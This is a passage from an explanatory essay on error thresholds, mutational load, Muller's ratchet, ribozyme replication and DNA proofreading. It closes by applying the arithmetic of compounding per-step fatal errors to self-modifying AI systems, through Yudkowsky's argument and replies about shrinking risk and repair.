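*Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics* (Velten, Pinheiro and Castro e Silva, 2024) uses a model with the same inequality as Eigen's, but σ is the number of offspring instead of an advantage over rivals. Each organism leaves σ offspring and then dies, and any offspring with a copying error also dies. Each generation therefore multiplies the population by σQ, so the population survives only if L < ln(σ)/μ and goes extinct above that limit. With two offspring and an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 69 letters.

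Velten and colleagues also consider organisms that survive one error per copying but die of two. In the same example, this tolerance raises the limit from about 69 letters to 167 by the exact version of their condition, but only to 118 by their approximate formula. However, their model treats a survivor with one error as undamaged when it reproduces, so errors never build up across generations. This probably makes tolerance look more useful than it is.

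A different formula appears in Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*. If each error lowers fitness by a fraction s, copying a sequence of L letters costs μLs of fitness on average. Frank requires this to be less than the maximum fitness, which he sets to 1, so

L < 1/(μs).

With an error rate of 10^−4 and errors that each reduce fitness by 1%, Frank's limit is a million letters, against 23,000 in Eigen's model with σ = 10. The limits differ mainly because the first error in Eigen's model removes 90% of fitness and later errors have no effect, whereas each error in Frank's model removes a little. Frank's condition is also lenient, because it rules out only sequences so long that a single round of copying would remove all their fitness. A population can be seriously harmed at much shorter lengths. At half of Frank's limit in this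 example, U is 50, and by the load formula average fitness is e^(−50) times that of the best type.

### How the threshold depends on the fitness landscape

A fitness landscape assigns each sequence a fitness, pictured as height. Eigen's simplest landscape is one sharp peak on a flat plain. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, complains that much of the later theory covered only this landscape, and that people then treated the results as general predictions.

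Eigen's limit on length depends on his assumption that a single error removes the master's whole advantage. Suppose instead that the landscape is smooth, and every error lowers fitness by the same fraction s, whatever other errors are present. In a very large population, each position then has its own balance between mutation and selection, and the share of individuals with an error at that position is about μ/s. This share reaches 100% when μ equals s, so selection can preserve any letter whose loss lowers fitness by more than μ. With an error rate of 10^−4, it can preserve every letter whose loss lowers fitness by more than 0.01%, in a sequence of any length. A long sequence still has a heavy load, though, and hardly any individual will be free of errors.

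Smooth landscapes also need not have a sharp threshold. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007), in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*, calculated what happens to 50-letter sequences in a two-letter alphabet when each error lowers fitness by 1%. As the error rate rose, the population drifted smoothly away from the best sequence. It still became nearly random at error rates far below 50%, the rate at which copying itself is random.

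Takeuchi and Hogeweg were mainly replying to Wilke's claim that a landscape with lethal mutants has no error threshold. Wilke argued that the mutants on Eigen's plain displace the master sequence because there are so many of them, and dead mutants can't do that. Relying on a proof by Wagner and Krall, he concluded that if enough errors always lead to death, a few individuals will remain on the peak at any error rate, at least in an infinite population of constant size. Takeuchi and Hogeweg pointed out that in the proof, all genotypes form a chain and each can mutate only into its neighbour. Real sequences have many neighbours, and several letters can change in one copying.

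Making 95% of all mutants lethal, scattered at random among the possible sequences, produced a sharp threshold on a landscape that had lacked one. The threshold came at a higher error rate than the gradual loss seen without lethal mutants, and at lower error rates for longer sequences. A likely reason is that when nearly all mutants die, most surviving offspring are exact copies, which keeps the population near the best sequence until the error rate reaches the threshold. In a simulation of about 100,000 individuals with an error rate of 2.5%, the population's common ancestors switched at random between two distances from the best sequence.

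Much of the disagreement is about where the lethal mutations are. Suppose they all fall at fixed positions, where an error kills any sequence, master or mutant. These positions then handicap both equally, so they cancel out in the formula of Tejero and colleagues. With σ = 10 and an error rate of 1%, a sequence of 300 letters is above the usual limit of 230. But if 100 of its positions are lethal, only the other 200 count towards the limit, and mutants don't displace the master. If every error is lethal, there are no living mutants to displace it, and the only danger is extinction.

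Harmless mutations raise the limit too. If a share α of errors leaves the master's function intact, Tejero and colleagues' condition becomes, to a close approximation,

L < ln(σ)/(μ(1 − α)).

About 60% of mutations in dengue virus had no detectable effect. At that share, the limit would rise from 230 letters to about 575. The exact sequence would keep changing, but its function would survive, performed by many equivalent sequences. The limit therefore depends on whether the aim is to preserve a text or what the text does.

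A landscape can also have several thresholds. Bull and colleagues give an example with 40 positions, where fitness falls in steps as mutations accumulate. As the error rate rises, the population first loses the unmutated type and settles on the step with 5 to 14 mutations, then drops to the step with 15 to 31. It never settles on the step with 1 to 4 mutations, which is fitter than either but so narrow that copying errors soon push sequences off it. Similarly, one would expect mutation to scramble the least important letters of a real genome first.

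Recombination helps selection maintain information, but it can also make a population lose its best sequence at a lower error rate. Bull and colleagues say this is partly because, near the threshold, the few carriers of the best sequence mostly mate with mutants, and recombination breaks the sequence up. Mutants can also recombine to recreate it, and Bull and colleagues regard the question as open.

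### Survival of the flattest

A fragile sequence leaves many damaged copies, so it can lose to one that replicates more slowly but tolerates errors better. Biologists call this survival of the flattest because the winner occupies a lower but broader fitness peak.

Tejero and colleagues give an example with two strains that cannot mutate into each other. Strain A's master replicates at a rate of 10 and its mutants at 6, while the rates for strain B are 8 and 5. A's master is more fragile. At an error rate of 1% per letter, errors spoil 14% of its copies, compared with 7% of B's. Multiplying each master's replication rate by the share of its copies that remain sound allows the two to be compared. The mutants' rates stay the same because mutants in the model cannot get any worse.

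| Error rate per letter | A's master | A's mutants | B's master | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.4 | 6.0 | 7.0 | A |
| 3.5% | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.3 | B |
| 5% | 4.7 | 6.0 | 5.6 | A's mutants |

At an error rate of 3.5%, the winner is strain B, which replicates more slowly than strain A but tolerates mutations better. At 5%, strain A returns, but without its master sequence. Its mutants tolerate further mutations even better than B does, and they now outgrow it. Tejero and colleagues argue from cases like this that an error catastrophe is survival of the flattest within one strain.

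The advantage of a broad peak increases with the number of traits that can go wrong. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, starts from the biological case and gives a formula for a smooth, bell-shaped peak. Let d be the number of traits, and let ν be the square of the typical mutation's size divided by the peak's width. The population's long-run growth rate is the height of the peak multiplied by

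(2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2).

With ten traits and mutations a tenth as large as the fitness peak is wide, a population grows at 61% of the rate of its best type. With the same mutations on a peak twice as wide, it would grow at 78% of that rate. Even if the wider peak were 20% lower, its population would therefore grow slightly faster, at a relative rate of 0.62 (0.80 × 0.78) compared with 0.61.

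Researchers have seen the effect in digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with random errors. Wilke describes a study in which Comas and colleagues used programs with 54 to 272 instructions. At high mutation rates, the flatter strain consistently beat the fitter one, even in populations of only 250. In 2005, Wilke knew of no experiment that clearly showed the effect in a virus, but Harris credits a 2007 study by Sanjuán and colleagues with confirming it.

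### Losing the best sequence and dying out

A population can survive the loss of its best sequence, as strain A does, or go extinct while that sequence is still dominant. Bull and colleagues distinguish these outcomes by the number of sound offspring each type produces per parent. The best type disappears when its number falls below a rival's, and the population goes extinct when the number falls below one for every type.

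In one of their examples, the best type has three offspring and the second-best has two, and errors spoil the best type's offspring twice as often. When errors spoil 50% of the best type's offspring and 25% of the second type's, each has 1.5 sound offspring. At higher error rates the second type takes over, and it survives until errors spoil half of its offspring. If the second type had only 1.2 offspring before errors, the best type would fall below one sound offspring before it fell behind the second type, and the whole population would die out without crossing an error threshold.

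In its usual form, Eigen's model can't represent extinction because it holds the population size constant. Geneticists call this soft selection. Under hard selection, a population with low average fitness shrinks. As with Wallace's bears, the outcome depends on whether something other than health limits the population's size.

The distinction matters for lethal mutagenesis, the idea of treating viral infections with drugs that raise the virus's error rate until it dies out. Some of these drugs resemble the building blocks of RNA, so the virus incorporates them into its genome and later miscopies them. Crotty, Cameron and Andino (2001), in *RNA virus error catastrophe*, tried this on poliovirus with the drug ribavirin. At a dose that made mutations 9.7 times as frequent, the viral genomes lost 99.3% of their ability to infect after a single round of infection. *Potential Benefits of Sequential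 Inhibitor-Mutagen Treatments of RNA Virus Infections* refers to extensive evidence that mutagenic drugs can drive RNA viruses extinct, and explains the extinction by Eigen's threshold. *Arenaviruses and Lethal Mutagenesis. Prospects for New Ribavirin-based Interventions* likewise describes the method as pushing a virus into error catastrophe.

Bull and colleagues reject this explanation, as does Wilke. An error catastrophe replaces one viable type with another, so the patient would still be infected. Mutational load alone is enough to explain the poliovirus result. If fatal mutations strike genomes at random and average five per genome, e^(−5), or 0.7%, of genomes will have none, which matches the share of infectivity that survived. About a third of single mutations are fatal in similar viruses, so around 15 mutations per genome would give an average of five fatal ones.

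The same reasoning shows how far a drug must raise the error rate. Suppose each infected cell would lead to ten more if copying were perfect. The load reduces this to 10e^(−U), which falls below one when U exceeds 2.3. Wilke cites estimates that many RNA viruses already have about one mutation per genome per copying, so they may be close to this limit. In *Lethal mutagenesis and evolutionary epidemiology*, the critical rate likewise depends only on how fast the best genotype grows and how mutations affect it. If lethal mutations cause most of the loss in growth, the critical rate is the best genotype's growth rate divided by the share of mutations that are lethal. The formula doesn't include σ because the virus's rivals don't affect the critical rate.

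A much-publicised limit of about six mutations per genome per generation is also a limit on survival. Harvard University's *‘Speed limit’ found on rate of evolution* reports that Eugene Shakhnovich and his colleagues derived it from a model in which an organism dies if any of its essential proteins becomes too unstable to hold its shape. The limit doesn't test Eigen's formula because it comes from protein chemistry. Eigen's threshold would fall at six errors per copy only if the master sequence replicated about 400 times as fast as its mutants.

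Mutagenic drugs may also work in other ways. *Lethal mutagenesis of an RNA plant virus via lethal defection* describes one in which defective viruses interfere with the healthy ones around them. In that case, damaged copies do more harm than you would expect from the number of fatal errors.

Bull and colleagues think the name given to the process makes no practical difference so long as the virus dies, but Wilke warns that the wrong theory could lead to poor treatment decisions. Doctors might fear that a dose too weak to eliminate the virus would help it evolve resistance by adding mutations. But Bull and colleagues point out that a permanently raised error rate also lowers the virus's average fitness and keeps it off narrow fitness peaks, some of which may be the adaptations doctors fear. Which effect is larger depends on the fitness landscape, and nobody knows real landscapes well enough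 to say.

According to Bull and colleagues, no one had demonstrated an error threshold in a real population as of 2005. It would be hard to recognise, but one sign would be a population that steadily loses slightly useful letters throughout its genome while keeping the essential ones. They thought the best place to look was a test tube of naked RNA molecules, where a short working sequence might displace a slightly better long one because it has fewer letters to miscopy.

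### Muller's ratchet

All of this assumes populations large enough for chance not to matter. In a finite population without recombination, Muller's ratchet can remove the best type well below any error threshold. By the Poisson distribution used to derive the load, a share e^(−U/s) of the population has no harmful mutations, so in a population of N individuals this class numbers about

N e^(−U/s).

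In a population of 10,000 with U = 0.1 and s = 0.02, about 67 individuals carry no harmful mutations. Eventually, by chance, none of them will leave an unmutated descendant. The individuals with one harmful mutation are then the fittest left, and they can be lost in the same way. Each turn of this ratchet lowers the fitness of the best surviving type by a fraction s, so after 100 turns that type would have 13% of the fitness of the original mutation-free type.

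With U = 1 and s = 0.1, the formula gives a mutation-free class of 0.45 individuals. A class smaller than one individual can't last, so the ratchet starts turning almost at once. Recombination can stop the ratchet by recreating the lost class. Without recombination, a lineage depends on mutations that reverse the damage or compensate for it.

Mild mutations are especially dangerous here, even though they produce the same load as more harmful ones. If s in the first example were 0.005 instead of 0.02, a population would need nearly 500 million members to have, on average, even one without harmful mutations. The load then understates the problem, because it measures fitness against the best type, which the ratchet keeps making worse.

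The ratchet and the error threshold can look alike because the best sequence vanishes in both cases. The threshold is a matter of rates, so it exists even in an infinite population, and Wilke notes that its position depends only weakly on population size. The ratchet depends on chance, so it disappears in an infinite population but can turn at any error rate above zero if the population is small enough. Above the threshold, a finite population loses its best sequence much faster than the ratchet alone would remove it, because selection and chance then act in the same direction.

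Under hard selection, the ratchet can end in extinction, which biologists call mutational meltdown. As mutations accumulate and fitness declines, the population shrinks, and a smaller population loses its best class sooner, so the decline speeds up. If the 10,000 individuals in the first example fell to 1,000, there would be about seven in the best class instead of 67. A single line of descent is even more vulnerable because it has only one individual in each generation, so any harmful error in the copy immediately becomes part of the best version left.

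## How did life get past the limit?

Genomes did become long, so copying must have become more accurate. Modern cells copy DNA with enzymes, molecules that speed up particular chemical reactions, and the instructions for making them take up many letters. *Real ribozymes suggest a relaxed error threshold* (Kun, Santos and Szathmáry, 2005) describes this difficulty, known as Eigen's paradox, as "no enzymes without a large genome and no large genome without enzymes". With an error rate of 1% and a master that replicates ten times as fast as its mutants, Eigen's formula allows 230 letters, while the gene for one typical protein has about a thousand.

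The problem is smaller if the first enzymes were made of RNA. RNA can store a sequence, as DNA does, but some RNA molecules, called ribozymes, also work as enzymes. In the RNA world theory of life's origin, a ribozyme that copied RNA served as both the genome and the machine that copied it. It would still have had to copy itself accurately enough for the copies to work. Until recently, the known RNA-copying ribozymes had about 150 to 300 letters, and none could copy its own sequence, according to *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (Gianni, Kwok and colleagues, 2026).

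### Cooperation and its parasites

In the 1970s Eigen and Schuster proposed that several short replicators could share the information that a single long one could not keep. If the limit is 100 letters, ten replicators could hold 1,000. If they competed, the one that copied fastest would displace the other nine. Eigen and Schuster therefore arranged them in a ring, which they called a hypercycle, where each member helps to copy the next. A member that displaced the others would lose the help it depends on.

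Small cooperative networks work in the laboratory. *Biomathematical enzyme kinetics model of prebiotic autocatalytic RNA networks* describes an experiment in which pieces of RNA assembled into ribozymes through cooperative cycles, and networks with three members grew strongly. But these molecules joined ready-made pieces, so the result is only weak evidence that a hypercycle could survive errors in copying single letters.

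The main weakness of the hypercycle is that its members gain no direct benefit from helping others. A mutant that receives help but gives none is a parasite, and copying errors constantly produce parasites. According to *Survival of RNA Replicators Is Much Easier in Protocells*, parasites also arise when chemistry creates new random sequences.

Even a single kind of ribozyme has this problem. If the molecules mix freely, a working copier is no more likely than a parasite to meet another copier and get copied. In Eigen's terms, its advantage σ is 1, and since ln(1) is zero, the maximum length is zero. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* (Higgs, 2026) reports simulations in which working copiers disappeared from a well-mixed population at any error rate above zero.

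Copiers can survive if they mostly help their own relatives. Higgs describes a model of molecules stuck to a surface, where each copier copies a neighbour and the new molecule settles nearby. Copiers then form clusters and benefit from each other, while parasites do badly once they have displaced the copiers around them. The copiers survived as long as no more than about 14% of copies had a harmful error. For a 45-letter ribozyme in which every letter matters, this would allow about one error per 300 letters. The exact figure depends on how fast the model's molecules replicate and break down, but it is much stricter than Eigen's limit, which would be about one error per 20 letters with a σ of 10.

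Compartments work better than surfaces. Suppose a vesicle, a tiny bubble with a fatty membrane, contains four copiers and four parasites. These double to eight of each, and the vesicle then divides, splitting them at random between two daughters. One daughter might get six copiers and two parasites, leaving two copiers and six parasites for the other. The first daughter then grows and divides faster, so selection among vesicles removes parasites even though selection within a vesicle favours them. In Higgs's comparison, copiers in vesicles survived higher error rates and slower replication than copiers on surfaces. Vesicles can also keep several kinds of ribozyme together, which is hard on a surface when there are many kinds.

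This depends on vesicles holding few copies of each type and dividing often. A vesicle with thousands of each type would nearly always divide into two similar daughters, leaving little variation for selection to act on. Frank points out that decay within groups increasingly dominates as more rounds of replication take place within them for each round of selection between them. Compartments therefore deal with parasites and let short genes work together, but an error threshold remains.

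### How many errors a ribozyme can tolerate

In Eigen's simplest model, every change to the master sequence is harmful. But a ribozyme can often keep working after a change, because its function depends largely on the shape it folds into. Two letters that pair with each other can often be replaced by another pair without altering that shape.

Kun and colleagues used laboratory data to estimate how much this helps. They chose two natural ribozymes that cut RNA, one with 144 letters and one with 50. Experimenters had measured the activity of 183 mutants of the longer ribozyme and 142 of the shorter one. From these measurements and a program that predicts how RNA folds, Kun and colleagues estimated the activity of any sequence of the same length. About 26% of single-letter changes to the longer ribozyme were harmless, as were about 22% of those to the shorter one.

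They then simulated populations of 10,000 molecules at different error rates. The longer ribozyme's function could survive error rates of up to 5.3% per letter, and the shorter one's up to 14.4%. With a single sharp fitness peak, as in Eigen's model, the limits were only 1.4% and 4.2%.

Kun and colleagues extended these results to longer genomes and calculated that an error rate of 0.1% would allow 7,000 to 8,000 letters. This is enough for more than 100 genes of 70 letters each, which may be all that a simple RNA-based organism needs. Harmless mutations account for only part of this length. The calculation uses a σ of about 350, because the average mutant in the simulations hardly worked. With that σ, Eigen's original formula already allows about 5,900 letters, and counting 22% of mutations as harmless raises the limit to about 7,500.

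An error rate of 0.1% is typical of the less accurate viral enzymes, which are proteins. The best figure Kun and colleagues had for a ribozyme was 3%, which would allow a sequence of about 250 letters. That is long enough to include the ribozyme itself, but the ribozyme could add only about 14 letters to a growing strand. Kun and colleagues also call it "an admitted leap" to apply the tolerance of RNA-cutting ribozymes to one that copies RNA.

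Later work by the same group supports part of the method. Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry (2014) found in *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* that the share of single-letter changes that are harmless is a very good guide to how common harmless mutants are overall. This helps because a laboratory can test every single-letter change to a short ribozyme but not every combination of changes.

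### What RNA-copying ribozymes can do

Copying RNA takes two steps. The copier first builds a complementary strand, in which each letter pairs with a letter of the original, and then uses that strand as a template to rebuild the original. Errors can enter at both steps. By 2013 a ribozyme could make a strand of more than 200 letters, longer than itself, but only from favourable templates, and its own sequence was not one of them.

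In *RNA-catalyzed evolution of catalytic RNA*, Papastavrou, Horning and Joyce (2024) tested whether one ribozyme could copy another accurately enough for the second to evolve. They had it copy the hammerhead, a ribozyme of about 34 letters that cuts RNA. In each of eight rounds, the copying ribozyme made the hammerhead's complement and then copied that to make new hammerheads, and the researchers kept those that could still cut. Protein enzymes multiplied the survivors between rounds.

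One line used an older copying ribozyme, 52-2, which got 81.4% of letters right over the two steps. By the third round, more than half of its hammerheads had at least five mutations, and by the eighth their activity was barely detectable. The other line used 71-89, a descendant of 52-2 that got 89.1% right. Its hammerheads kept working, and the most successful variants became several times fitter than the original. They cut RNA somewhat less well but were much easier to copy.

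This is close to the test-tube demonstration of an error threshold that Bull and colleagues hoped for in 2005. The ribozyme copied 27 of the hammerhead's letters, 10 of which tolerate no change. If only those 10 mattered, 13% of the copies made by 52-2 would work, compared with 32% of those made by 71-89. By Eigen's formula, the hammerhead would survive with 71-89 but not with 52-2 if working copies were between about 3.2 and 7.8 times as likely as faulty ones to reach the next round. Faulty molecules did sometimes get through, so an advantage of this size is plausible. However, Papastavrou and colleagues ran only one line with each ribozyme, and 52-2 needed four times as much magnesium, which itself makes copying less accurate.

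The 71-89 ribozyme has 182 letters, far more than a hammerhead. Papastavrou and colleagues estimate that it would need to copy 97–98% of letters correctly to sustain its own evolution.

A shorter copier would need less accuracy. Gianni and colleagues searched about 10^13 random RNA sequences and found three small, unrelated ribozymes that could copy RNA. They improved one of them into QT45, which is only 45 letters long. It builds strands from blocks of three letters, which bind more firmly than single letters and help hold the template open.

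QT45 made its own complement from a mixture of all 64 possible blocks, with 94.1% of letters correct. In a separate reaction, it made a copy of itself from the complement, but only when the experimenters supplied just the blocks it needed and one ready-made six-letter piece. Each reaction produced about 0.2% of the possible yield in 72 days. Under standard conditions, half of the ribozymes break down in about 117 days, so over a third would be lost during those 72 days.

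Accuracy is also a problem, since only about 11% of the full-length complements were perfect. If copying them back from mixed blocks were equally accurate, about 1% of copies would be perfect after both steps, and QT45 would have to replicate more than 80 times as fast as its average mutant to persist. Although QT45 is short, most changes to it reduce its activity, often severely. When Gianni and colleagues modelled a population using the measured effects of these changes, fewer than 0.5% of its members were active. About 12% would be active at 97.4% accuracy, which a larger ribozyme has achieved.

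No ribozyme has crossed the threshold for copying itself. Higgs writes that the ribozyme QT45 demonstrates "the ability of ribozymes to self-replicate", but Gianni and colleagues say that it probably needs to become faster and more accurate before it can sustain itself. *Cryo-EM of a nucleotide-polymerizing ribozyme enables its predictive improvement* (Szokoli, Hingey and colleagues, 2026) adds that no ribozyme can yet copy itself from single RNA letters.

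Progress has been quick, though. Attwater, Augustin and colleagues (2025), in *Trinucleotide substrates under pH–freeze–thaw cycles enable open-ended exponential RNA replication*, used changes in acidity and temperature to keep a ribozyme copying RNA through repeated cycles. Researchers can also now use ribozyme structures to see what needs fixing. Szokoli and colleagues worked out the three-dimensional structure of an ancestor of 71-89 and found that one end was sticking to another part of the molecule. They changed one letter in the ribozyme and one in the template to free that end, and copying became about 1.6 times as fast. Strutzenberg, Horning and colleagues (2026), in *Structure of an RNA polymerase ribozyme replication complex*, captured the structure of a ribozyme while it was copying and found that its parts were arranged much like those of modern protein enzymes.

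Early life may have escaped the paradox in small steps. A slightly more accurate copier can maintain a slightly longer sequence, and some longer sequences will be better copiers. Each step is possible only if the improved copier is short enough for its predecessor to maintain until the new one takes over.

### Proofreading and repair

Some errors get filtered out even without an enzyme. After a wrong letter joins a growing strand, the next letter joins more slowly, so faulty strands often remain unfinished. The finished strands are more accurate on average, but the process also leaves many useless fragments.

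Cells do much better by checking each letter several times. The enzyme that copies DNA, called a polymerase, has a pocket that closes properly only around a correctly matched pair, so it rejects most wrong letters before adding them. If it does add one, the end of the new strand fits badly and copying slows down. The loose end then tends to slip into a second site, which proofreads the strand by cutting off the last few letters so that the polymerase can try again. After the polymerase moves on, mismatch repair proteins scan for pairs that don't match and remove a stretch of the new strand, which is then copied again.

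The following table gives rough error rates for bacteria, with the maximum length that Eigen's formula allows when σ is 10.

| Copying by | Errors per letter | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing of letters alone | 1 in 100 | 230 |
| Adding selection by the polymerase | 1 in 100,000 | 230,000 |
| Adding proofreading | 1 in 10 million | 23 million |
| Adding mismatch repair | 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion |

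The proofreading and main mismatch repair genes of the bacterium *E. coli* take up only about 6,000 of the genome's 4.6 million letters. A genome copied without either system could easily hold these genes, and with them it could grow thousands of times longer.

Mismatch repair also depends on identifying which strand contains the error. Either letter in a mismatch could be the original, so choosing one at random would make half of the errors permanent. *E. coli* marks its DNA with small chemical groups, but only some time after copying it, so for a while the new strand can be identified because it is unmarked.

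The error rates multiply only if each layer can handle what the previous one lets through. In 1996 Iwona Fijalkowska and Roel Schaaper reported that *E. coli* could not survive with its proofreading fully disabled. Extra copies of a mismatch repair gene kept the bacteria alive, as did a change that made the polymerase insert the correct letter more often. Mismatch repair probably could not keep up with the number of errors that reached it without proofreading.

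### Coronaviruses

Most RNA viruses have no proofreading, and most of their genomes are shorter than 15,000 letters. Coronaviruses have about 30,000 letters and an enzyme that removes wrong letters from new RNA. This is expected if accuracy limits length.

Experiments that disable the enzyme give a more direct test. Disabling it in a mouse coronavirus and in the virus that caused SARS in 2003 raised the number of mutations about 15 to 20 times, but both viruses survived. Normal coronaviruses make roughly one error per million letters, or about 0.03 per genome. Twenty times that is 0.6 per genome, still below the roughly one that Wilke gives for many RNA viruses, so survival is not surprising. The mouse virus became fitter over 250 rounds of growth in the laboratory without regaining its proofreading.

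The viruses that cause MERS and COVID-19 did not survive the same treatment. The proofreading enzyme probably has other roles in making viral RNA, and losing those could have killed them, so this result doesn't show that they need proofreading to stay below the limit.

Proofreading may not be the only way for an RNA virus to have a long genome. In 2024 researchers described a sponge virus that has a genome of about 40,000 letters and no known proofreading enzyme. It may correct errors in some undiscovered way, or its genome may tolerate them unusually well. So although coronaviruses fit the theory, they don't prove that RNA genomes above a particular length need proofreading.

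### Why error rates fall, and where they stop

In 1991 the geneticist John Drake compared error rates in microbes that store their genes in DNA. Longer genomes had lower error rates per letter, so the number of errors per genome was nearly the same in all of them.

| Organism | Genome length | Errors per letter per copying | Errors per genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| M13, a virus of bacteria | 6,400 | 7.2 × 10^−7 | 0.005 |
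| Lambda, a virus of bacteria | 48,500 | 7.7 × 10^−8 | 0.004 |
| *E. coli* | 4.7 million | 5.4 × 10^−10 | 0.003 |
| Baker's yeast | 14 million | 2.2 × 10^−10 | 0.003 |

This pattern is called Drake's rule. Whole-genome sequencing has since given a lower figure for *E. coli*, around 0.001 errors per genome, but the number of errors per genome still varies much less than genome length does.

The error threshold doesn't explain the rule. Even with a σ of only 2, Eigen's formula would allow 0.69 errors per genome, more than a hundred times as many as these microbes make. Some other pressure must have kept favoring accuracy long after their error rates had fallen below the threshold.

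Mutational load can favour more accurate copying. Mean fitness is e^(−U), where U is the harmful mutation rate per genome, so reducing U from 0.003 to 0.002 raises mean fitness by 0.1%. In an asexual population, a variant that copies more accurately keeps this advantage, because its descendants inherit both the accuracy and genomes with fewer harmful mutations. The advantage depends on errors across the whole genome, so selection favours greater accuracy per letter in longer genomes.

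But each further improvement in accuracy brings a smaller benefit. The biologist Michael Lynch argues that accuracy stops improving when the benefit is too small for selection to overcome the effects of chance, a limit he calls the drift barrier. Chance matters more in small populations, so they should have higher error rates.

Take a human population with an effective size of 10,000, in which each parent passes on about one new harmful mutation and each mutation lowers fitness by 0.1%. A variant that made copying 1% more accurate would prevent 0.01 mutations per child. Recombination would separate it from a typical mutation after about two generations, so its advantage would be about

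0.01 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.00002, or 0.002%.

In a population of this size, chance outweighs advantages below about 0.005%, so selection would hardly favour the variant. Without recombination, the variant would keep the full benefit of preventing each mutation, and its advantage would be around 1%. Recombination therefore weakens selection for preventing harmful mutations, even though it makes them easier to remove.

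Humans have a higher error rate per letter per generation than bacteria or yeast, as the drift barrier predicts, although a human generation also includes many more rounds of copying. The barrier explains bacterial error rates less well. Reducing the error rate of *E. coli* by 10% would prevent up to 0.0001 harmful mutations per copying. Selection could favor an advantage of that size in a population of more than about 10,000, and bacterial populations are usually far larger. Lynch's explanation is partly that mutations damage the copying machinery much more often than they improve it, so selection has to work against a steady decline. Greater accuracy may also require more time and energy.

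Error rates can also rise when selection favours it. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli*, one population acquired a defect that raised its mutation rate about a hundredfold. The defect probably spread because it arose in bacteria that also acquired useful mutations. Later, when useful mutations had become rarer but harmful ones kept arising, variants that cut the rate by about half spread. Eigen's formula sets a maximum length for a given error rate, so as error rates evolved over the history of life, the maximum length changed too.

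## Does a small chance of error at each self-modification add up to near-certain failure?

Most species survive a steady rate of fatal copying errors because they consist of many individuals. Suppose one daughter cell in 10,000 has a copying error that kills it. A growing population of bacteria is hardly affected, because other cells replace the dead ones. But if you followed a single line of descent, picking one daughter at random after each division, you would have a 37% chance of still having a living cell after 10,000 divisions and about a 0.005% chance after 100,000. A program that rewrites itself and keeps only its latest version is like that single line.

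### How fatal errors compound

Call an error fatal if it permanently ruins a system's abilities or goals. Errors that a system can tolerate need a different calculation, which weighs them against the gains from each rewrite. If every self-modification has a chance p of a fatal error, however well the earlier ones went, the chance of surviving n modifications is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

The chance of failure depends almost entirely on pn, the expected number of fatal errors in n steps. When pn is 1, that chance is about 63%.

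| Chance of a fatal error per step | Failure within 1,000 steps | Within a million | Within a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Yudkowsky has used this arithmetic in online discussions about AI. He argued that over a billion self-modifications, any "conditionally independent" chance of damage to a system's goals sums to about 1. By "conditionally independent" he meant that each step carries a fresh risk, even if all the earlier steps went well.

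Taken literally, "any" is too strong, since a one-in-a-trillion chance of error per step would add up to only 0.1% over a billion steps. But it would be very hard to know that the chance was so low. Keeping that total below 1% requires a risk per step below one in 100 billion, and showing this by testing alone would take about 300 billion trials without a failure.

Yudkowsky concluded that designers should look for a method with no separate risk at each step. He thought this might be possible because a computer chip is a highly predictable environment in which a system could prove things about its own code. Suppose the system accepts a new version only with a proof that the version keeps the same goals, and every proof relies on the same axioms and proof checker. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms or the checker are faulty, the risk from this source is 1% whether the system modifies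 itself once or a billion times. With a separate 1% risk at each step, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a failure would be 0.004%.

He did not claim this would be perfectly safe, and he allowed that the eventual method might resemble logic without using theorems. Hardware faults would also bring back a small risk at every step, unless redundancy, such as voting between several copies, made it negligible.

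### Risks that shrink

One reply is that the risk per step may fall. If the chances of fatal error at successive steps are 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, they add up to at most about 1.1%, however many steps there are. The system then has almost a 99% chance of never failing, even though every step carries some risk.

The risk has to fall quickly enough, though. If it is 1% at the first step, 1%/2 at the second and 1%/3 at the third, the total risk over a billion steps is about 19%, and approaches 100% as the steps continue. If it falls with the square of the step number, to 1%/4 at the second and 1%/9 at the third, the total risk never exceeds 1.7%.

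Others in the discussion asked what would make the risk fall. Humans or simpler AIs might solve problems for the system between its modifications, but this would take time, and nobody could be confident in advance that they would succeed. The system might instead use its growing abilities to check each change more carefully. But it would need a reason to do so, and it could equally accept a risk of one in 10 billion per modification to save computing power. At that rate, the chance of failure would be 9.5% over a billion modifications and nearly 100% over a trillion.

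A system that planned to modify itself a billion more times would have good reason to keep lowering the risk of error at each step. Reducing that risk from one in 10 billion to one in 100 billion would raise its chance of surviving all the modifications from about 90% to 99%. But if it cared mainly about the next hundred steps, it would gain almost nothing from the same improvement. This resembles the drift barrier in biology, where copying stops getting more accurate once the benefit of further accuracy is too small for selection to act on.

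We can also state the requirement without proofs. Let X measure a system's quality from 0 to 1, where 0 is a catastrophe from which it never recovers. Suppose every modification leaves X at least as high on average as before. Since X can't exceed 1, the chance that it is above 0 at any later time is at least its average at that time. That average is at least the starting value of X. A system that starts at 0.95 therefore has at least a 95% chance of never reaching 0, even if each step can go wrong.

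This condition rules out a constant risk of catastrophe. If some systems drop to 0 at every step, the others have to improve to keep the average up, and they can't improve forever when the maximum is 1. The condition therefore amounts to requiring that risks shrink, and critics objected that it doesn't explain how to achieve this. Its proponent replied that it at least suggests a rule of taking risks only when they should yield information that reduces later ones. Yudkowsky asked what would provide the guarantee for each step, since a statistical test may no longer apply once the system faces a new situation.

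### Repairing earlier mistakes

The fourth or tenth version might also find and fix a bug that the designers left in the first, so it is wrong to assume that the bug will survive a billion modifications.

The effect of repair depends on how often it comes too late. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models an AI agent's work on a long task with three rates. At each step, errors enter at a rate q, the agent recovers from an existing error at a rate r, and an existing error causes failure at a rate b. If these rates are small, about b/(b + r) of errors eventually become fatal, so the fatal risk per step is roughly

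q × b/(b + r).

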